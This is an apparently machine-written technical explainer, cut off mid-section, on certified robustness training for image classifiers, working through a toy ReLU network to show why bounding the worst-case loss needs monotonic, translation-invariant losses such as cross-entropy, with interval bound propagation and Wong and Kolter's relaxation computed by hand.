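# Monotonic and translation-invariant loss functions in certified robustness training

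## Scores, losses and the worst case

Certified training methods build classifiers whose answers provably stay the same under small changes to the input. They are a response to adversarial examples, inputs that look to a person just like a correctly classified original but that a neural network misclassifies. Ordinary training minimizes a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the loss that holds for every change an attacker is allowed to make. This bound is much easier to compute if the loss function is monotonic and translation-invariant, two properties that describe how the loss responds to the scores the network gives each class.

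### From an image to a loss

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. *Loss Functions* (Krishna, 2026) uses the example of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The list passes through a sequence of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as an affine map, which multiplies the input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants, followed by an activation function. The most common activation function is the ReLU, max(0, a), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer usually has no ReLU. It outputs one number z_k, called the score or logit, for each class k, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

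A toy network shows all the steps. Its images have two pixels, with brightness x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and there are three classes: cat, dog and ship. The first layer computes

u₁ = 5x₁ − 5x₂ and u₂ = 5x₁ + 5x₂ − 4.5,

and applies a ReLU to each, giving h₁ = max(0, u₁) and h₂ = max(0, u₂). The second layer computes the scores

z_cat = h₁ + 1, z_dog = h₂ and z_ship = −h₁.

Suppose the image (0.6, 0.4) shows a cat. Then u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0.5, and the ReLUs change neither. The scores are 2 for cat, 0.5 for dog and −1 for ship, so the classifier is right.

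Softmax turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Here the three powers are 7.389, 1.649 and 0.368, so the probabilities are 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, here −ln 0.786 = 0.241. The loss has no upper limit and approaches zero as that probability approaches one.

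Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between scores. For each incorrect class k, let d_k = z_k − z_y, where y is the correct class. A negative d_k means the correct class has the higher score. Many papers use the opposite sign. The cross-entropy then equals ln(1 + Σ e^(d_k)), with the sum over the incorrect classes. For the cat, d_dog = −1.5 and d_ship = −3, which again gives 0.241.

The hinge loss uses the same differences, summing max(0, d_k + 1) over the incorrect classes, so a class adds nothing once the correct score leads it by at least 1. The toy image has a hinge loss of zero. Krishna works through an example with a misclassified image of a cat, which scores 3.2 for cat, 5.1 for car and −1.7 for frog. The car class contributes 5.1 − 3.2 + 1 = 2.9 and the frog class contributes nothing, so the loss is 2.9.

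### The worst case over a perturbation set

A claim that a classifier resists small changes has to specify the perturbation set, which contains every altered input the attacker is allowed. This set is usually an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, which contains every image whose values each differ from the original's by at most ε. Colour values in digital images are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set ε = 8 on that scale for CIFAR-10. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, rescaled the values to run from 0 to 1, which made the same radius 8/255, or about 0.031. Each of an image's 3,072 values can then move by about 3% of its range, independently of the rest. Even if only whole-number levels are allowed,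 a typical value has 17 options, so the set can contain as many as 17 to the power 3,072 images, a number with 3,780 digits.

The worst-case loss is the highest loss anywhere in this set:

worst-case loss = max over x′ in the perturbation set of L(z(x′), y).

Mądry and colleagues framed robust training as a min-max problem: choose the weights that minimize the average worst-case loss.

The toy network is small enough to work out by hand. Let ε = 0.1, so that x₁ runs from 0.5 to 0.7 and x₂ from 0.3 to 0.5. Where the second ReLU is active, d_dog = u₂ − u₁ − 1 = 10x₂ − 5.5, which is at most −0.5, and where it is inactive, d_dog is at most −1. The other difference, d_ship = −2h₁ − 1, is at most −1. The image (0.5, 0.5) reaches both maxima, with scores 1, 0.5 and 0, so the worst-case cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−0.5) + e^(−1)) = 0.680. Cat still has the highest score in this worst case, so the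 classifier is robust at the original image.

This calculation does not scale because of the activation functions, as *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explained. Once the state of every ReLU is known, active or inactive, the network is an affine map, and maximizing a score difference is a linear program that computers can solve quickly. But n ReLUs can have up to 2^n combinations of states. The aircraft-control networks checked in *Reluplex* had 300 ReLUs each, and the largest model that Gowal and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had about 230,000 hidden units. Clever search can skip many combinations, but *Reluplex* also argued that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm for it stays fast as networks grow. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) found and repaired flaws in the proof, and showed that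 the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, illustrates the hardness of exact verification with a network that can be built from any graph. The network has an input x_i between 0 and 1 for each node i. Its output is the sum, over all edges between nodes i and j, of ReLU(x_i − x_j) + ReLU(x_j − x_i), which equals |x_i − x_j|. The output reaches its maximum at some setting where every input is 0 or 1, and there it equals the number of edges between the nodes set to 0 and the nodes set to 1. Maximizing the network over the box of allowed inputs therefore solves MaxCut, the classic hard problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them.

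Soltanalian proved, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that exact verification remains hard in general even when random noise is added to the weights. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that, if another standard conjecture holds, naive enumeration is essentially the best possible method for some closely related questions, such as whether a ReLU network's output is ever positive. These results do not show that a typical trained network is hard to check, and exact solvers do succeed on moderately sized ones. Gowal and colleagues ran such a solver after training, with a limit of ten minutes per image. Using one during training would require an answer for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images on every pass through the data.

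### Attacks from below, relaxations from above

An attack searches the perturbation set for a point with high loss. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, moves the result back into the set if it has left, and repeats. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 within a radius of 8. In the toy network, a first step of 0.05 moves the input from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.55, 0.45) and raises the cross-entropy from 0.241 to 0.408. A second step reaches (0.5, 0.5), where the cross-entropy is at its true maximum of 0.680.

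Every point that an attack visits lies in the perturbation set, so its loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Training on these points is called adversarial training. The bound may well be close. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conceded, though, that isolated higher maxima could exist. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that the network is robust. Gowal and colleagues ran PGD on a handwritten eight with 200 steps and 10 restarts and found no misclassified version, but an exhaustive search of the same perturbation set found one that the network classified as a two.

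A relaxation bounds the maximum from above by replacing the set of scores that the network can reach with a larger set of simpler shape. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, used a convex set, over which maximization is much easier. The highest loss over the larger set is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the larger set, it also does so everywhere in the true set, and no allowed attack can succeed. A relaxation can raise false alarms, because the larger set may contain a losing combination of scores that no allowed attack can produce. Certified training minimizes an upper bound of this kind, alone or in combination with attacks.

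Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, define certified accuracy as the share of test inputs for which the network is provably robust. They consider it alongside clean accuracy, the share that the network classifies correctly without any attack. On the same test images, the true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack.

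That range can be very wide. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, compared two networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The first, trained adversarially, classified 78.16% of unaltered images correctly and 41.62% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, but its certified accuracy was 0.0%. The second, trained on a mixture of attacks and bounds with the first network as a teacher, reached 55.13% on unaltered images, 36.80% under attack and 35.8% certified. The certified figures cover only the first 500 test images. The zero means that the verifier could not prove any of those 500 safe within its time limit, not that a successful attack exists for every image, so the first network's robustness at this radius remains largely unknown. The second network's robustness is known to within about a point, but its accuracy on unaltered images is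 23 points lower.

### Interval bound propagation by hand

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the relaxation that needs the least compute. It carries a lower and an upper limit for every unit through the network, layer by layer. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) states the rule for an affine layer by separating positive from negative weights. For an upper limit, IBP multiplies each positive weight by its input's upper limit and each negative weight by its input's lower limit. For a lower limit, it swaps the two input limits.

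In the toy network, the inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [0.5, 0.7] and [0.3, 0.5]. The upper limit of u₁ = 5x₁ − 5x₂ is therefore 5 × 0.7 − 5 × 0.3 = 2, and its lower limit is 5 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.5 = 0. The same rule gives u₂ the limits −0.5 and 1.5. An equivalent method, which appears in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), uses the centre and radius of each interval. It passes the centres through the layer as usual and multiplies the radii by the absolute values of the weights. Here the output centres are 1 and 0.5, and both output radii are 5 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.

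A ReLU never decreases, so we can apply it to each limit, which turns [−0.5, 1.5] into [0, 1.5]. A unit like u₂, whose interval includes both negative and positive values, is called an unstable ReLU because it may be active or inactive depending on the perturbation. One more affine step gives the limits on the scores.

| Quantity | Value at (0.6, 0.4) | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
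| u₁ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| u₂ | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| h₁ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| h₂ | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Cat score | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Dog score | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Ship score | −1 | −2 | 0 |

Each limit is exact here, but no single image produces both the highest dog score and the lowest cat score. The dog score reaches 1.5 only at (0.7, 0.5), where the cat score is 2, and the cat score falls to 1 only at (0.5, 0.5), where the dog score is 0.5. The intervals don't record which image produced which score, so the check compares a dog score of 1.5 with a cat score of 1, and a robust image fails. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) attributes the looseness of interval arithmetic to ignored dependencies like this one, and adds that the looseness grows from layer to layer.

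This often makes the limits useless for deep networks trained without regard to the intervals. But computing the limits takes only about as much work as two ordinary passes through the network, and Gowal and colleagues showed that training on them pushes the weights towards values for which they are tight. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best certified training methods of 2026 still rely on IBP.

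### Two properties of a loss

Training requires an upper limit on the loss, but the intervals only limit the scores. Suppose the cat score lies between 1 and 3, the dog score between 0 and 1.5, and the ship score between −2 and 0. If the loss is an arbitrary function of the scores, finding its highest possible value takes another maximization, over a box with one dimension per class. De Palma names two conditions on the loss that make this search unnecessary.

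Monotonicity means that the loss never falls when an incorrect class's score rises and the other scores stay fixed. For example, raising the dog score of the original image from 0.5 to 1.5 increases the cross-entropy from 0.241 to 0.505. Translation invariance means that adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged. Scores of 12, 10.5 and 9 give the same probabilities as 2, 0.5 and −1, and so the same cross-entropy.

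A loss with both properties reaches its highest value in the box at a known corner, where the correct class's score is at its lower limit and every incorrect class's score is at its upper limit. In the toy network, the scores at that corner are 1 for cat, 1.5 for dog and 0 for ship. The cross-entropy there is 1.104, compared with a true worst case of 0.680, and the hinge loss is 1.5, compared with a true worst case of 0.5. Gowal and colleagues used the cross-entropy at this corner to train their networks. Wong and Kolter's 2018 theorem applies the same two properties to limits on the differences between scores.

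## The 2018 theorem: bounding the loss through score differences

Wong and Kolter released their paper in November 2017 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018. Earlier defences against adversarial examples had a poor record. Defensive distillation, for example, looked effective until stronger attacks defeated it. Wong and Kolter wanted a guarantee that would hold against every attack within the perturbation set, even if the attacker knew the network's weights.

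Other researchers had begun to train networks with guarantees of this kind. Six months earlier, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derived a guarantee from how fast the score differences can change near an image and added a penalty on that rate of change to the training loss. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, released a few days before Wong and Kolter's paper, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) used semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization over matrices, to bound the score differences of networks with one hidden layer. They also used the bound as a penalty.

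A penalty doesn't change the loss it is added to, so it works with any loss. Wong and Kolter instead replaced the scores inside the loss with bounds, and some losses stop being upper bounds after that substitution. In an early version of their paper, they avoided the problem by starting from a hinge loss, max(0, 1 + the largest d_k), which contains the score differences explicitly, so each difference can be replaced by its upper bound. But they considered the hinge loss less effective in practice than cross-entropy, so they needed a condition that covered both. In the early version, they required a "convex monotonic" loss. In the published version, they dropped convexity and required translation invariance instead.

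### The definitions

Let z be the list of scores, y the correct class, and **1** a list of ones of the same length as z.

Translation invariance: L(z + a**1**, y) = L(z, y) for every z and every number a.

Monotonicity: L(z′, y) ≥ L(z, y) whenever z′_y = z_y and z′_k ≥ z_k for every incorrect class k.

The second definition lets several incorrect scores rise at once, but this is no stronger a condition than letting them rise one at a time. Neither property requires the loss to be convex or even continuous. Together, they imply that raising the correct class's score, z_y, can't increase the loss, because by invariance it has the same effect as lowering all the incorrect scores by the same amount, and monotonicity covers that case.

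Wong and Kolter defined invariance but not "monotonic". Later papers give the intended meaning. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) requires the loss to increase in every output except the correct class's, and De Palma uses the same condition. The most literal reading, that the loss never falls when any score rises, would make the theorem useless, because the only translation-invariant losses with that property are constants. To see this, take any two lists of scores and add a constant to every entry of the second, large enough that each exceeds the matching entry of the first. Adding the constant doesn't change the second list's loss, so the first list's loss is at most the second's. The same argument works with the lists swapped, so the two losses are equal.

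### The proof

The proof starts from an arbitrary allowed input x′ with scores z(x′), and has three steps.

**Subtract the correct class's score.** In the definition of invariance, choose a = −z_y(x′). Each incorrect class's entry becomes z_k − z_y = d_k, and the correct class's entry becomes 0. Therefore

L(z(x′), y) = L(d(x′), y), where d_y(x′) = 0.

The loss now depends only on the score differences. Wong and Kolter's proof has "≤" at this point, although invariance gives equality. The theorem holds either way, but the weaker sign obscures that this step does not loosen the bound. The subtraction also prepares for the next step, which uses monotonicity. Monotonicity compares score lists that have the same entry for the correct class. That entry usually changes with the input, but after the subtraction it is 0 for every input.

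**Replace each difference by its own maximum.** Let m_k be the highest value of d_k anywhere in the perturbation set, with m_y = 0. Each d_k(x′) is at most m_k, so monotonicity gives

L(d(x′), y) ≤ L(m, y).

The right-hand side is the same for every x′. It is therefore also an upper bound on the loss at the worst x′.

**Replace each maximum by a limit that is easier to compute.** Let U_k be any number that is at least m_k, with U_y = 0. A second use of monotonicity gives L(m, y) ≤ L(U, y), and the whole chain is

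worst-case loss ≤ L(m, y) ≤ L(U, y).

The last expression is the bounded loss. For cross-entropy, it equals ln(1 + Σ e^(U_k)), where the sum is over the incorrect classes. *Certified Training* (2022) uses the same expression and takes the differences in the same direction.

The first inequality in the chain is an equality if a single allowed input reaches every maximum. In the toy network, the image (0.5, 0.5) does this. Otherwise the bound may combine the best attack towards one class with the best attack towards another, even if no single image achieves both. The tightness of the second inequality depends only on how close the limits U_k are to the true maxima.

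### What fails without each property

A loss that sums max(0, z_k + 1) over the incorrect classes penalizes every incorrect score above −1, however high the correct score is. This loss is monotonic and convex but not translation-invariant, and the early version's condition would have admitted it. The unaltered toy image has scores of 2 for cat, 0.5 for dog and −1 for ship, so its loss is 1.5. The true maxima of the differences are −0.5 for dog and −1 for ship. Putting these into the formula in place of the scores gives 0.5, which is less than the loss before any attack.

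If a loss is translation-invariant, limits on the score differences are enough to bound it. Without invariance, a valid bound would need limits on the scores themselves. Separate limits on the scores can be much less informative than limits on their differences, as the toy network's intervals showed.

A loss that adds (d_k + 1)² over the incorrect classes pushes the correct class to lead each of the others by exactly 1. It is translation-invariant and convex, but not monotonic. The unaltered image has differences of −1.5 and −3, so its loss is 0.25 + 4 = 4.25. At the maximum differences, −0.5 and −1, the loss is 0.25. Because this loss penalizes leads larger than 1, and the maximum differences correspond to the smallest leads, replacing each difference by its maximum can give a value below the worst loss.

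### Computing the limits

The theorem accepts valid limits from any source. Wong and Kolter obtained theirs from a convex relaxation of the ReLUs. Suppose the input a of a ReLU lies between a negative number p and a positive number q. The ReLU's output h = max(0, a) follows a bent line. The relaxation allows every h in the triangle between that bent line and the straight line that joins its two ends:

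h ≥ 0, h ≥ a and h ≤ q(a − p)/(q − p).

In the toy network, only the second ReLU is unstable. Its input u₂ lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so the third condition becomes h₂ ≤ 0.75u₂ + 0.375. When u₂ = 0.5, the real ReLU outputs 0.5, but the relaxation allows any value from 0.5 to 0.75. ReLUs that are always active or always inactive need no relaxation.

All these conditions are linear, and so is each score difference as a function of the last hidden layer. Finding the highest d_k that the relaxation allows is therefore a linear program. For dog, the quantity to maximize is h₂ − h₁ − 1. The first ReLU is always active, so h₁ = 5x₁ − 5x₂. Substituting the upper limit on h₂ gives

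d_dog ≤ −1.25x₁ + 8.75x₂ − 4,

which is highest at (0.5, 0.5), where it equals −0.25. For ship the relaxation gives the exact maximum, −1.

| Source of the limits | Limit on d_dog | Limit on d_ship | Cross-entropy at the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| True maxima | −0.5 | −1 | 0.680 |
| Linear program | −0.25 | −1 | 0.764 |
| Intervals | 0.5 | −1 | 1.104 |

The linear program gives a tighter bound than the intervals because it accounts for how both hidden units depend on the same two pixels. It still loses 0.25 at the unstable ReLU.

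### One backward pass instead of a linear program

A real network would need one linear program per incorrect class for every training image, each with about as many variables as the network has units. Solving them all at every training step would take far too long. Wong and Kolter avoided this by using duality. Every linear program has a dual, a second optimization problem, and any permitted solution of the dual bounds the answer to the original. They could therefore use a good permitted solution without finding the best one.

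Wong and Kolter showed that a backward pass through the network, similar to backpropagation, produces such solutions. The pass starts at the outputs with a coefficient of +1 for the incorrect class and −1 for the correct class, then multiplies the coefficients by the transposed weight matrix of each layer in turn. At each ReLU, it multiplies the coefficient by 1 if the ReLU is always active, 0 if it is always inactive, and q/(q − p) if it is unstable. The dual allows any factor between 0 and 1 for negative coefficients at unstable ReLUs, but they used q/(q − p) there too, which makes the whole pass linear.

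For dog in the toy network, the pass starts with −1 for cat and +1 for dog. The second layer's weights turn these into −1 for h₁ and +1 for h₂. The first ReLU is active and keeps its −1, while the unstable one multiplies its coefficient by 1.5/2 = 0.75. The first layer's weights then give −5 + 3.75 = −1.25 for x₁ and 5 + 3.75 = 8.75 for x₂, the same coefficients as before. The limit is the sum of three terms:

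- −1.625, the value of this linear function at the original image, including the constants that the layers add;
- 0.1 × (1.25 + 8.75) = 1, the most that a perturbation of radius 0.1 can add;
- 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, an extra charge for the unstable ReLU.

The total is −0.25, the same as the linear program's answer. In larger networks the shortcut can give a looser limit than the full program. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the full program exactly, but this did little to close the gap between existing fast verifiers and PGD attacks. Faster shortcuts were therefore not the main source of looseness in the networks they tested. They concluded that this whole class of relaxations has an inherent barrier to tight verification.

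The theorem needs a limit for every class. Wong and Kolter obtained all of them in one pass by starting from a matrix instead of a single list of coefficients. In their notation it is e_y**1**ᵀ − I, where e_y is a column with a 1 in the correct class's position and zeros elsewhere, and I is the identity matrix. With the classes in the order cat, dog, ship, and cat correct, the matrix is

| Row | Cat column | Dog column | Ship column |
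|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Ship | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The dog column represents the cat score minus the dog score, and the ship column the cat score minus the ship score. The method flips the signs to begin the pass, computes lower limits on these differences, and flips the signs again to obtain the limits U_k. The cat column contains only zeros, so the correct class's entry is 0, as the proof requires. The resulting list, here (0, −0.25, −1), replaces the scores in the ordinary cross-entropy. Gradients can be computed through every step, so the usual training algorithms can minimize the bounded loss.

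The pass also needs the limits p and q for each hidden unit. Wong and Kolter computed these layer by layer with the same method, treating each hidden unit as an output. For the first layer, the limits are the same as with intervals. For later layers they are generally tighter, because the pass traces each unit back to the pixels instead of assuming that the units before it vary independently. Computing these limits takes the most computation, because it requires one pass through the network for every input dimension and another for every unstable ReLU.

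### The certificate

The limits also show whether a prediction is safe. Suppose U_k is negative for every incorrect class. Then, for every allowed input x′,

z_k(x′) − z_y(x′) = d_k(x′) ≤ m_k ≤ U_k < 0.

The correct class has the highest score throughout the perturbation set, so no allowed change can alter the prediction. The toy image passes this test, with limits of −0.25 and −1, although it failed with intervals. Wong and Kolter's formal statement also accepts limits of exactly zero, which allows a tie, but in their explanation they require strict inequality.

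This argument does not involve a loss function, so the certificate applies to any ReLU network, however it was trained. Monotonicity and translation invariance are needed only to turn the bounds into a training objective.

Checking the certificate requires the correct label, which a deployed classifier doesn't have. Wong and Kolter proposed using the predicted class instead. If the certificate holds for that class, every image within ε receives the same prediction, so the input can't be an altered version of an image that the network would classify correctly as something else. If the certificate fails, the system flags the input. This catches every adversarial example within the radius, but it may also flag harmless images.

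### Results in 2018

Wong and Kolter's main experiment used MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The network had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, followed by two fully connected layers. They also tested their method on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing in the same format), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a dataset for recognizing human activities.

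| Dataset and radius | Training | Clean error | Error under PGD | Proved upper bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Standard | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Certified | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Standard | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Certified | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Human activities, 0.05 | Standard | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
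| Human activities, 0.05 | Certified | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Standard | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Certified | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

The proved bound is the share of test images without a certificate, so the certified accuracy on MNIST was 94.18%. The true worst-case error of the network with certified training lies between 4.11% and 5.82%. For the standard network, it lies between 81.68% and 100%, because the method certified none of the images. Certified training added 0.73 percentage points to the clean error on MNIST, but more than 12 points on Fashion-MNIST.

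The only earlier bound of this kind for MNIST was 35%, which Raghunathan and colleagues obtained for a network with a clean error of 4.2%. Part of the improvement came from using a deeper, convolutional network, which the earlier method could not handle. When Wong and Kolter trained the smaller networks that Raghunathan and colleagues had used, they obtained a lower robust error but a higher clean error.

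Training on the bound also tightened it. On random networks, the relaxation became much looser as ε grew. Wong and Kolter then trained networks with one hidden layer on the human-activity data at five radii from 0.05 to 1. In each case, the proved bound was at most 0.6 points above the error under a simple one-step attack. However, the networks trained at the largest radii were very inaccurate, with a clean error of 81.80% at ε = 1.

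The MNIST network took about five hours to train on a single graphics processor, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. In the worst case, the computation grew with the square of the number of hidden units. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) made the growth linear by estimating the sums that required the most computation from a fixed number of random vectors, and reduced the proved error on MNIST from 5.8% to 3.1%.

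Bounds that took much less computation were already available. Wong and Kolter compared their relaxation with naive layer-by-layer bounds like those of IBP, using a network with random weights, two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 units and two outputs. At ε = 0.05, the network's first score actually ranged from 1.81 to 1.85, and their relaxation gave nearly the same range. The naive bounds ran from −11.68 to 13.47, a range more than 600 times as wide. Wong and Kolter concluded that such bounds were of little use for robust classification.

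Within a year, Gowal and colleagues had successfully trained networks on exactly these limits. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained their best network for MNIST at ε = 0.1 with intervals in its first part and attacks in the rest. Its clean error was 0.84%, and they used a stronger verifier than Wong and Kolter's to prove that its error under attack was at most 1.48%.

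## Which losses have the two properties

Wong and Kolter listed cross-entropy, the hinge loss and the zero-one loss (1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a right one) as translation-invariant. But several functions are called "hinge loss", and one of the best known does not meet the conditions of their theorem.

### Three hinge losses

The hinge loss comes from the support vector machine (SVM), originally a classifier for two classes. An SVM outputs one number, whose sign decides the class. The margin m is the output if the correct class is the positive one, and minus the output otherwise, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − m). With three or more classes, there is one score per class, and how to define the margin is less obvious.

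In 1998, Weston and Watkins compared the correct class with each incorrect class separately and added up the results:

Σ max(0, 1 + d_k).

This is the hinge loss from the toy example. Crammer and Singer (2001), in *On the Algorithmic Implementation of Multiclass Kernel-based Vector Machines*, generalized the margin differently, as the correct class's lead over its closest rival. Their loss is

max(0, 1 + the largest d_k),

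which is also the loss that Wong and Kolter started from in their early version. If d_dog = 0.5 and d_ship = 0.2, the Weston-Watkins loss is 1.5 + 1.2 = 2.7 and the Crammer-Singer loss is 1.5. Both depend only on the score differences, and neither falls when a difference rises, so both have the two properties.

Three years later, Lee, Lin and Wahba, in *Multicategory Support Vector Machines*, warned that the common practice of training one two-class SVM per class can fail. If no class has a probability above one half, for example, every one of these SVMs may reject the input. They required the K scores to sum to zero and used the loss

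Σ max(0, z_k + 1/(K − 1)),

again summed over the incorrect classes. Without the constraint, this loss is monotonic but not translation-invariant, because adding a constant to every score changes it. With the constraint, no score can rise while the others stay fixed, so the definition of monotonicity no longer applies.

Subtracting the average score from every score before computing the loss would enforce the constraint and make the loss translation-invariant, but the loss would no longer be monotonic. Suppose the scores are 0 for cat, 3 for dog and −3 for ship, and cat is correct. The average is zero, so the loss is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, all of it from dog. If the ship score rises to −1.5, the average rises to 0.5 and the centred dog score falls to 2.5. Ship still contributes nothing, so the loss falls to 3.

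Requiring the scores to sum to zero can make a loss classification-calibrated, which means that driving its average to the minimum, with unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier, also drives the error rate to its minimum. According to *Unified Binary and Multiclass Margin-Based Classification* (Wang and Scott, 2023), the Lee-Lin-Wahba loss is calibrated only if the scores sum to zero, and neither the Weston-Watkins loss nor any convex loss based on Crammer and Singer's margin is calibrated.

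Calibration can fail with the Crammer-Singer loss. Suppose an image is a cat with probability 0.4, and a dog or a ship with probability 0.3 each. If all three scores are equal, the loss is 1 whatever the label. If cat leads the others by 1, the loss is 0 when the label is cat and 2 otherwise, or 1.2 on average. Minimizing the average loss therefore favours a tie over ranking cat, the most likely label, first.

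This weakness need not matter much in practice. *A Unified View on Multi-class Support Vector Classification* (Doğan, Glasmachers and Igel, 2016) demonstrated limitations of the Crammer-Singer loss, but according to Wang and Scott, it also observed that Weston-Watkins SVMs perform well even with a lot of label noise. Cross-entropy is calibrated and has both properties that the bound requires.

### One template for all the classes

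A loss for two classes is usually written as a function ψ(m) of the margin, with the same ψ for both labels. Wang and Scott worked out which multi-class losses have a similar form. They considered losses that are translation-invariant, meaning that they depend only on the differences between scores, and permutation-equivariant, meaning that they treat all classes alike, so if the classes swap names, their losses swap in the same way.

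Wang and Scott proved that a single function ψ of K − 1 numbers, which they call the template, determines every such loss:

L(z, y) = ψ(the list of margins z_y − z_k for all incorrect classes k).

The margins are the negated score differences, −d_k. The template is symmetric, so the order of the margins doesn't matter. Conversely, every symmetric function of K − 1 numbers is the template of exactly one loss of this kind.

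Translation invariance makes the loss for a label, say ship, a function of ship's margins over the other classes. Swapping the names of the other classes can't change this loss, so the function is symmetric in those margins. Swapping the names of ship and cat turns the loss for ship into the loss for cat, so the same function gives both losses.

The template for cross-entropy is

ψ(m) = ln(1 + Σ e^(−m_k)).

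Wang and Scott also separated the label from the scores. They start from the last class's margins, whatever the label is, and multiply them by a matrix that depends on the label. This matrix is the identity for the last class, and for any other class it is the identity with that class's column replaced by −1s. In the toy network, the last class is ship, and its margins over cat and dog are −3 and −1.5. Multiplying them by the matrix for cat, which has rows (−1, 0) and (−1, 1), gives 3 and 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, which are cat's margins over ship and dog.

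The theorem does not guarantee monotonicity, which requires that the template ψ never rise when a margin grows. The loss that adds (d_k + 1)² over the incorrect classes, which broke the bound in the previous section, fails this condition even though its template, Σ (1 − m_k)², is symmetric. Wang and Scott used a strict version of the condition in their proof that a large family of losses is calibrated, which requires every partial derivative of the template to be negative everywhere.

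The bound holds without permutation equivariance. For example, a cross-entropy loss that gives errors on cats double weight treats the classes differently, so it has no single template, but it is still monotonic and translation-invariant.

### One condition instead of two

As the previous section showed, a loss with both properties never rises when the correct score rises. A translation-invariant loss can also behave this way without being monotonic, so checking only the effect of raising the correct score does not establish monotonicity. In the centred Lee-Lin-Wahba loss, raising the correct score lowers all the centred incorrect scores, so the loss never rises. But this loss is not monotonic, because in the example above it fell when the score for ship, an incorrect class, rose.

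Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training*, stated their assumptions directly in terms of differences. They assumed translation invariance, and also the following condition. Take two lists of scores z and z′ with differences d and d′:

if d_k ≤ d′_k for every class k, then L(z, y) ≤ L(z′, y).

They called this condition monotonicity, but it is stronger than the definition used so far and is equivalent to the two properties together.

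Suppose first that the condition holds. The lists z and z + a**1** have the same differences, so neither loss exceeds the other. The two losses are therefore equal, which makes the loss translation-invariant. The loss is also monotonic, because if some incorrect scores rise while the correct score stays fixed, no difference falls, so the loss doesn't fall either.

Now suppose the loss has both properties. Invariance gives L(z, y) = L(d, y) and L(z′, y) = L(d′, y). The lists d and d′ both have a zero in the correct class's position, so monotonicity gives L(d, y) ≤ L(d′, y), and the condition holds.

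Bertsimas and colleagues therefore do not need to assume invariance separately. The weaker definition of monotonicity does not imply invariance, because the unconstrained Lee-Lin-Wahba loss is monotonic in the incorrect scores but not invariant.

A differentiable loss has both properties if and only if its partial derivatives with respect to all the scores sum to zero everywhere and those with respect to the incorrect classes' scores are never negative. Translation invariance requires the zero sum because the sum is the rate at which the loss changes when all the scores rise by the same amount.

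### Losses that pass

The partial derivatives of cross-entropy are p_k for each incorrect class and p_y − 1 for the correct class, where p is the list of softmax probabilities. For the toy image, they are 0.175 for dog, 0.039 for ship and −0.214 for cat, which sum to zero. Probabilities are never negative and always sum to one, so cross-entropy is monotonic and translation-invariant for all logits.

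Many other losses depend on the scores only through the correct class's probability,

p_y = 1/(1 + Σ e^(d_k)).

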